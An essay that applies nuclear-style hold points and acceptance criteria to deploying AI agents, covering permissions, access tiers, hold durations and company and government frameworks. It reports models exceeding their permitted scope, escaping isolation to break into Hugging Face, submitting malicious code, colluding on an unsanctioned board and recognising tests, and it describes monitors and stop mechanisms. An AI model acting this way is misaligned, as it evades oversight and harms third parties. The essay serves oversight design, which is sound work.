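Permissions are what the surrounding software lets an agent do, such as read files, change them, spend money, or deploy a program to customers. A company can list them exactly, but it can't measure how much more hazardous spending is than reading. Even which of the two is more hazardous depends on the setting, since read access to a hospital's records could do more damage than a $20 spending allowance. A single permission often does have a usable measure, such as dollars a day for spending.

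The limit has to be in the software. According to OpenAI, the instructions for an AISI test in July 2026 named certain systems as out of bounds, and models from two companies exceeded the permitted scope in some cases. Two of the 19 events AISI identified involved an OpenAI model. An instruction to a model is closer to Seabrook's 17 percent water-level limit, which the shift supervisor knew about but did not treat as binding, than to a protection system that trips the reactor automatically.

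A company can withdraw a permission at once, but this doesn't undo the agent's past actions. A payment may have already left the account, or a customer may have read the message. These lasting effects are a little like decay heat, except that there is no formula for how fast they fade.

The number of agents running together is easy to count and reduce, but its relation to hazard is less clear. Ten agents that can all exchange messages form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950, so the opportunities for one agent to mislead another may grow far faster than the number of agents. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an incident, investigated by METR, in which agents with an impossible task ended up collaborating on an unsanctioned message board. A company that has watched ten agents may not have seen how 100 will behave, just as years of running Quad Cities at the old power gave Exelon little warning of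 the resonance at higher power.

### The share of an organization's work

It matters a great deal whether an organization uses AI for 5 percent or 80 percent of its work, but that share is hard to measure, partly because people and models often work on the same task.

METR had a related difficulty assessing how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. It had unusually good access, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives METR's estimate as a speedup of about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3, which would be too imprecise for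 a hold point.

The share is also slow to lower. If the employees who used to do the work have left or are out of practice, switching off the AI leaves the work undone. A high share therefore makes every other step harder to reverse, so a company should probably watch it even if it sets its hold points by another quantity.

### Access tiers

Access tiers look more like a reactor's hold points than anything else AI companies already do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organizations an early version of its Mythos model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). At the time, it considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

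That June release had two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the public version, with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. By then, organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos.

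OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* also describes tiers. The Blue tier has general models and safeguards suited to defensive work, and the Red tier has specialized models for tasks such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company began offering its less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders days after it said it was delaying its next model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities it had seen in safety tests.

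A tier combines the number and kind of users with a set of safeguards and often a particular model. Between April and June, Anthropic changed all of these together, so two months of experience with the 150 organizations was only indirect evidence about the public release. The paired versions allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same model.

Even then, the safeguards change what users get. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on the Terminal-Bench benchmark because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests worked on the fallback model. A company that adds a safeguard therefore has to test the model and safeguard together, including whatever takes over when the safeguard triggers.

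### Released weights

A developer can also withdraw access and later restore it, as happened with Fable 5. Paddo reports that the model returned in July after an export ban, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page still carries the notice that access "has been restored."

A developer can reverse a step only while it controls the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Once the developer publishes them, or a thief copies them, other people can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no equivalent of a reactor scram to stop them. After that, no quantity the developer planned to raise in steps passes the test of reversal.

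Holding back one company's model also delays the spread of its capabilities for only a limited time. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on one of AISI's simulated network attacks and by about four months on some other tests. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run, as a long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI cautions that the narrowing gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

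### When the model itself changes

An operator raises the power of an existing reactor by withdrawing control rods, but a developer raises capability by replacing the finished model with a new version. Each step in capability is therefore also a change of system.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to count, but a company deploying a finished model cannot raise or lower it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process based on the US certification of aircraft types. Any model above a large compute threshold would need authorization before training, and the developer would estimate its capabilities along the way. The proposal uses the threshold to choose which models to examine, and its author worries that it may be inadequate even for that purpose.

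Capability has no agreed unit. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models in a useful order. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

Companies also define their most serious thresholds in words. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability Critical if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what test score would have triggered its next biology threshold.

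The clearest evidence of a jump between versions comes from AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. AISI gave the network stronger defenses than its earlier ones and did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on other hacking tests, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a more uneven rise:

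| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The older model did slightly better on the hard FrontierCyber challenges than on the easy ones, so the human difficulty labels did not match its performance. The new version ranged from no better to dramatically better than the older one, depending on the test.

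AISI ran its test with the models' safeguards off and no defenders on the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore shows what the models can do, and the public versions should be less dangerous. But it still matters for deployment. If a company had let GPT-5.6 Sol work inside its network for months without trouble, that would have been partly because the model couldn't break into much, so the record would not carry over to GPT-6 Astra.

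Few people expected the jump. In April, a model completed AISI's easier network attack for the first time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expected the harder test to last "for a lot longer," according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from 8 months to 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat the earlier projections. METR's staff have a similar problem with AI research skills, which are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

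### Several limits at once

Perhaps no single number tracks the hazard of an AI system. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius for temperature, where each additional unit means the same increase. Hazard is even harder to measure, since it also depends on how a model behaves and who is using it.

noze reports that on an OpenAI test of whether models exceed their assigned scope, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Averaging these results would hide the increase in attacks, which is the most important finding.

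This objection seems right, and it rules out simply copying the power ascension, but a company could still expand a deployment in steps. Operators of boiling-water reactors have to watch power and flow together. Similarly, a company could set joint limits on volume, permissions, unsupervised actions and the number of agents, allowing one to be high only when another is low. For example, an agent that can move large sums might handle ten cases a day, while one that only drafts letters might handle thousands.

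The comparison is limited because nobody has an equation for trading permissions against volume, as engineers have for trading power against flow. Four quantities with four levels each also give 256 combinations, which is too many to test. The company would have to choose a path through them, preferably changing one quantity at a time so that staff can tell what caused a problem.

A company would also have to keep the model fixed as it moved through the steps, or go back several steps when the model changed. This could be difficult when releases are close together. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, which left 84 and 69 days between versions. A company that wanted to finish its steps before the next release would need a program much shorter than Susquehanna's, which took six months, or would have to skip versions.

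*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent, argues that a difference between the two technologies can be a useful lesson, though critics often reject nuclear comparisons because AI is a general-purpose technology whose development is fast and uncertain. The useful difference here is that an AI model has no built-in equivalent of reactor power, so whoever deploys it has to decide what to limit as well as where to set the limit.

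### A refund agent in four steps

Imagine an online shop that wants an agent to handle complaints. All the figures are invented.

| Step | What the agent may do | Cases a day | Most it could pay out in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read orders and draft replies for an employee to send | 100 | $0 |
| 2 | Send the replies itself | 100 | $0 |
| 3 | Also pay refunds of up to $50 | 100 | $5,000 |
| 4 | The same as in step 3 | 1,000 | $50,000 |

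The first three steps add permissions while volume stays constant, and the last increases volume without changing permissions. Step 2 still carries risk even though the agent can't pay anyone, because it might promise a refund that the shop then has to honor.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases over ten days at step 3 without a wrongful refund. The true rate of wrongful refunds is then probably below 0.3 percent. At step 4, that would mean at most about three wrongful refunds a day, totaling $150, which the shop might accept.

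But a customer may find wording that always gets a refund, and post it online. The failures would then no longer be independent, and the shop could lose $50,000 in a day. A separate daily cap in the payment software would limit the loss. If about 2 percent of cases deserve a refund, the agent should pay out no more than about $1,000 a day, so a cap of $2,000 would leave room for a busy day. If something goes wrong, it takes staff seconds to withdraw the agent's permission to pay and return it to step 2, though they may not recover the money.

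Now suppose the developer releases a new version of the model while the shop is at step 4. The 1,000 clean cases came from the old version. The shop could start the new version at step 1 with 100 of the daily cases and leave the other 900 with the old version for as long as the developer still offers it. A reactor's owner can't do this, because a new core has to replace the old one.

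## What would acceptance criteria and hold points for AI have to contain?

A company that has decided which quantities to limit, such as an agent's permissions and daily tasks, still has to decide what it must see before it raises them. Nuclear practice suggests six requirements:

1. criteria that staff fix before they know the results;
2. two levels of response to a miss;
3. a written prediction before each step;
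4. a named person who releases the hold;
5. an independent check of the evidence that person relies on;
6. a rule for which updates need fresh approval.

AI developers already do some of this, though mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

### Criteria that come before the results

An ITAAC entry gives the test and the passing result years in advance. An AI criterion would also have to specify in advance the model version, the safeguards, the tasks, the number of trials, the scoring method and the limit. Otherwise, staff who want to release a model could see its score and then decide it is good enough.

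Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests, according to the change history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In October 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. The company explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Engineers call such an argument, with its supporting evidence, a safety case.

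The thresholds are also hard to define. One is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which Anthropic defines partly as making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows 9-fold, so two years' progress in one would mean 81-fold growth that year. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

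Anthropic is right that fixed tests can miss the danger. *Certified Safe* describes an American company that cleared a liquid medicine in 1937 after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. But a company can keep its fixed criteria and add new ones. As at Susquehanna, staff could tighten the tests freely but would need approval from outside the release team to loosen them.

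As a compromise on timing, *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer write the requirements and agree on an experiment for each one while the model is still training. The developer would run the experiments after training, when it could no longer choose easier ones.

### Two levels for a coding agent

Imagine an agent that repairs faults in a company's software. Programmers approve each change at present, and the next step would let the agent install minor changes itself. The company might use these criteria, in which all the figures are invented:

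| Subject | Level 1: stop, fix and repeat the test | Level 2: investigate, but testing may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent enters any system outside its permitted list | More than 1 blocked attempt per 1,000 tasks |
| Honesty | It hides a failure, for example by altering a log | Its account of its work is wrong in more than 1 percent of sampled tasks |
| Damage | It destroys data that staff cannot restore | Staff reverse more than 2 percent of its changes within a week |
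| Stopping | It is still acting 60 seconds after a stop order | It takes more than 10 seconds to stop |
| Monitoring | The monitor misses more than 5 percent of violations that staff plant | It misses more than 1 percent |

The monitoring row is there because no criterion covered the missing alarm during Susquehanna's blackout. The limit on blocked attempts is the most debatable, because one determined attempt to get around the permission system could matter more than a hundred clumsy ones, even if the system blocked them all. Someone therefore has to read the attempts and be able to treat a Level 2 miss as Level 1.

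OpenAI introduced something like a Level 1 response after an incident in 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Under the new monitoring, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

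This puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, as missing a Level 1 criterion does. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a model could keep acting for an hour. That is about a fifth of the time GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its quickest simulated network attack.

By November, OpenAI had described faster responses for models still in research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop is the closer equivalent of a reactor's protection system because it doesn't require a human decision.

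### A prediction before each step

Suppose the coding agent makes 0.4 blocked attempts per 1,000 tasks, and staff predict between 0.3 and 0.6 after the next step. A result of 0.9 would still be within the Level 2 limit, but it would show that staff had misunderstood something. A result of zero might show this too, because the agent could have found a route that the monitor doesn't cover. Reactor engineers treat unexpectedly strong control rods the same way.

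AI developers cannot yet predict their models' abilities nearly as well as reactor designers can predict the behavior of a core. Anthropic used to specify a sixfold buffer between its models and a dangerous capability, but replaced it with informal estimates in 2024 because the science did not support a precise figure. *Certified Safe* suggests that developers estimate before training how a model's abilities will grow, then compare those estimates with measurements at checkpoints to see how far off they were. This seems worth doing even without a regulator, since a company whose forecasts keep failing has a good reason to take smaller steps.

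### Who signs, and who checks the evidence?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

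OpenAI decides in a similar way. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. The people who sign also need capable staff to advise them. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but that the company says the team remains.

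A signature means little if the evidence describes the wrong system. At Diablo Canyon, engineers did careful calculations from a drawing of the wrong reactor. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by testing a different version from the one customers will use, or the right version with different safeguards. An independent checker should compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the released weights, confirm the settings, and look for gaps in the logs.

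Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers address several of the problems at Diablo Canyon. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the trust must approve the choice. They receive a nearly complete report and may publish criticism of it. But the policy's example of a reviewer to avoid is one that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. That description would not have excluded Cloud's firm, which got most but not all of its recent billings from Diablo Canyon.

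Unless the trust requests the review, Anthropic must obtain it only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers assess the company's report and do not have to rerun the tests. They may receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, although Anthropic hopes to complete the review before the board sees the report. Hatz describes a proposal by Stein and colleagues that would go further by having private auditors examine governance and security and a public body test the models in the cases that matter most for safety.

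### When does an update need fresh approval?

Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, not with every model. It promises a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. People can disagree about which models are "significantly" more capable, just as they can about which increases are "minimal" under section 50.59.

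Comparing a new model with those already analyzed is sensible, because several small improvements can add up to a significant one. But the trigger is capability, so it could miss a new version that is no more capable than the last one yet more likely to exceed its permissions.

For the coding agent, the company could require fresh approval if an update does any of the following:

- changes the model's weights;
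- gives the agent a new tool or permission;
- removes or weakens a safeguard or monitor;
- changes how staff measure a criterion;
- moves any result outside the range approved for the current step.

Staff could make other changes after repeating a standard set of tests. They should compare the results with those of the last fully approved version, not those of the version just before the change. If each update were allowed to raise the rate of blocked attempts by 10 percent over the previous version, eight updates could more than double it.

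### Who can stop a release today?

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these have served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. Developers can comply with the EU's Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), under which they write their own criteria for acceptable risk and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require an internal review of the safety case if a model reaches a critical capability level.

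The US government has chosen to make vetting voluntary. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up federal vetting of top models for national security risks (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). By comparison, the 1938 law on drug safety gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. The White House finished the vetting framework by August but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

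Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they set deadlines of December 31, 2026 for forming the team and hiring the auditor, and January 31, 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

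| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A risk assessment that management finds adequate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases |
| OpenAI's framework | Adequate safeguards once a model reaches its High threshold | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | An adequate safety case at a critical capability level | An internal governance body |
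| EU code and AI Act | The developer's own risk criteria and a report to the AI Office | The developer; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53 | A published framework and a report on the model | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| June 2026 order | Optional federal review | The developer |
| White House Accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | The developer |

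None of these arrangements requires an outside body's permission before release, whereas a nuclear plant needs the NRC's 103(g) finding before it can load fuel. They are closer to Vogtle's later holds, where the company judged its own results and sent a notice. But the NRC had approved Southern Nuclear's license conditions and could enforce them. At Anthropic, management proposes changes to the policy and the company's own board approves them. The policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026, less than three years after the first.

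Companies can still impose holds on themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones. It let each research project resume once that project met new security requirements. This was a real hold, but OpenAI did not publish which results would end it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

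### How long must a hold last?

As before, n clean tasks put the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Suppose a company handles 10,000 tasks a day and wants to expand to 100,000 with fewer than one severe failure a month. At the higher volume, it would handle

100,000 × 30 = 3,000,000 tasks a month.

The failure rate must therefore be below 1 in 3 million:

3/n < 1/3,000,000, so n > 9,000,000.

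At 10,000 tasks a day, 9 million clean tasks take 900 days. A 69-day hold, the time between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, would cover 690,000 tasks. If all of them were clean, we could conclude only that there would be fewer than about 13 severe failures a month at the new volume.

Smaller steps shorten the wait, because each one makes experience accumulate faster. The company could roughly double its volume each time and require the same assurance for the next step:

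| Tasks a day | Next volume | Total clean tasks needed first | Days at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 1.8 million | 180 |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 3.6 million | 90 |
| 40,000 | 80,000 | 7.2 million | 90 |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 9 million | 23 |

The total is about 383 days. That is much better than 900, but still several times the usual life of a model version.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that failures are independent, that future tasks resemble past ones, that the model, permissions and safeguards stay the same, and that staff notice every severe failure. If staff notice only half, the company needs 18 million clean tasks instead of 9 million. One observed failure would raise the requirement from 9 million to about 14 million.

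A good system could also fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate were half the permitted rate, the company would expect 1.5 failures in 9 million tasks, and the chance of seeing none would be about 22 percent.

For severe accidents, reactor owners rely on models that they check with tests. An AI company could likewise work out how a severe failure could happen and estimate the likelihood of each part. Suppose an agent can cause a severe failure only if it attempts a forbidden action and a separate software barrier lets it through. About 30,000 clean tasks would support a limit of 1 attempt in 10,000, and 3,000 blocked test attacks would support a limit of 1 barrier failure in 1,000. If the two were independent, the combined rate would be at most

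1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000,

or about 0.3 severe failures a month at 100,000 tasks a day. The company would need 33,000 trials instead of 9 million.

The weak point is the assumption that forbidden attempts and barrier failures are independent. An agent may make a forbidden attempt precisely because it has found a hole in the barrier, and the 3,000 test attacks may not have included that hole. The company would also have to think of the other ways to cause the same harm. Still, staff need a model like this as well as a clean record, because they can use the model to decide what to test, and a clean record alone provides very little evidence about rare harms.

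### What if the model recognizes the test?

Unlike a reactor core, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examined a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could therefore be partly due to the models recognizing the test. But telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks, so a belief that nothing was real doesn't easily explain its behavior.

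A large test can be much less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the remaining fifth of the trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that case is 15/n instead of 3/n. The number of clean trials required rises from 9 million to 45 million.

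One argument for hold points is that the agent does real work for real users during a hold. Staff can compare its behavior with its test results and treat a large difference as a failure to meet the acceptance criteria. They can also plant test cases among its ordinary tasks. These checks don't show how the agent will behave with more power. A model might act well only while its permissions are small or people are watching closely, so each new permission still needs limits that do not depend on the model's cooperation.

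Anthropic acknowledges that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and says its outside reviewers should understand how a test can mislead. It also expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. An independent check would then have to cover that analysis as well as the model.

### Can this work without a theory like reactor physics?

Reactor engineers understand neutrons, heat and water well enough to predict how a reactor should behave at the next power level. Nobody can similarly calculate what an AI agent will do with a new permission. Hatz's review also lists AI's "black box" nature and possibly ambiguous safety goals among the obstacles to nuclear-style oversight.

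This seriously weakens any claim that success at one step guarantees success at the next. But the NRC had a similar difficulty with reactor software, and required both a controlled development process and an independent backup. A company without a good theory can still take small steps, limit the damage each could do, and make sure it can reverse them, but it can't use theory to justify shorter tests.

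### What if rivals do not stop?

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The 2026 policy drops that unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

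Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Neither promise would apply in a close race with one careless competitor, although the company says it would still strongly consider a pause. Hatz cites Stafford and colleagues, who found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous, so a hold may be most useful in close races, where the promises are weakest.

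The objection has less force against holds on deployment than against a halt to development. A company can keep an agent at 10,000 tasks a day while it continues research and earns money from other uses. OpenAI's training pause was also short, at two weeks compared with 200 days for Seabrook's reactor after its failed test. But a 383-day hold would be very expensive if customers could buy the same service from a competitor that had no hold. A rule that covers every developer would solve this better than individual promises, and OpenAI favors joint action by developers combined with government intervention.

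### Would it cost too much?

Written criteria added costs at Vogtle, where one entry specified nitrogen for a flow test when air would have worked. An AI criterion that required a particular monitoring program would be too specific in the same way, and would become outdated faster. Anthropic says it no longer lists the exact safeguards that future models will need because it found such lists too rigid.

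Even well-written criteria take money, time and computing to meet. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it monitors, and says that the security work caused great expense and delay. *Certified Safe* counts regulatory overhead among the five main challenges for approval regulation. It also notes that American commercial aviation, which needs a regulator's approval for each type of aircraft, had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 while operating more than ten million flights a year. Approval rules are only one reason for that record, but they clearly did not prevent a large industry from operating.

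The burden also depends on how many decisions go through full review. Under section 50.59, reactor owners screen out about 99 percent of proposed changes before the eight questions. An AI company could likewise let an agent draft letters after a short check, and reserve long holds for agents that can move money, change important software or take actions nobody can undo.
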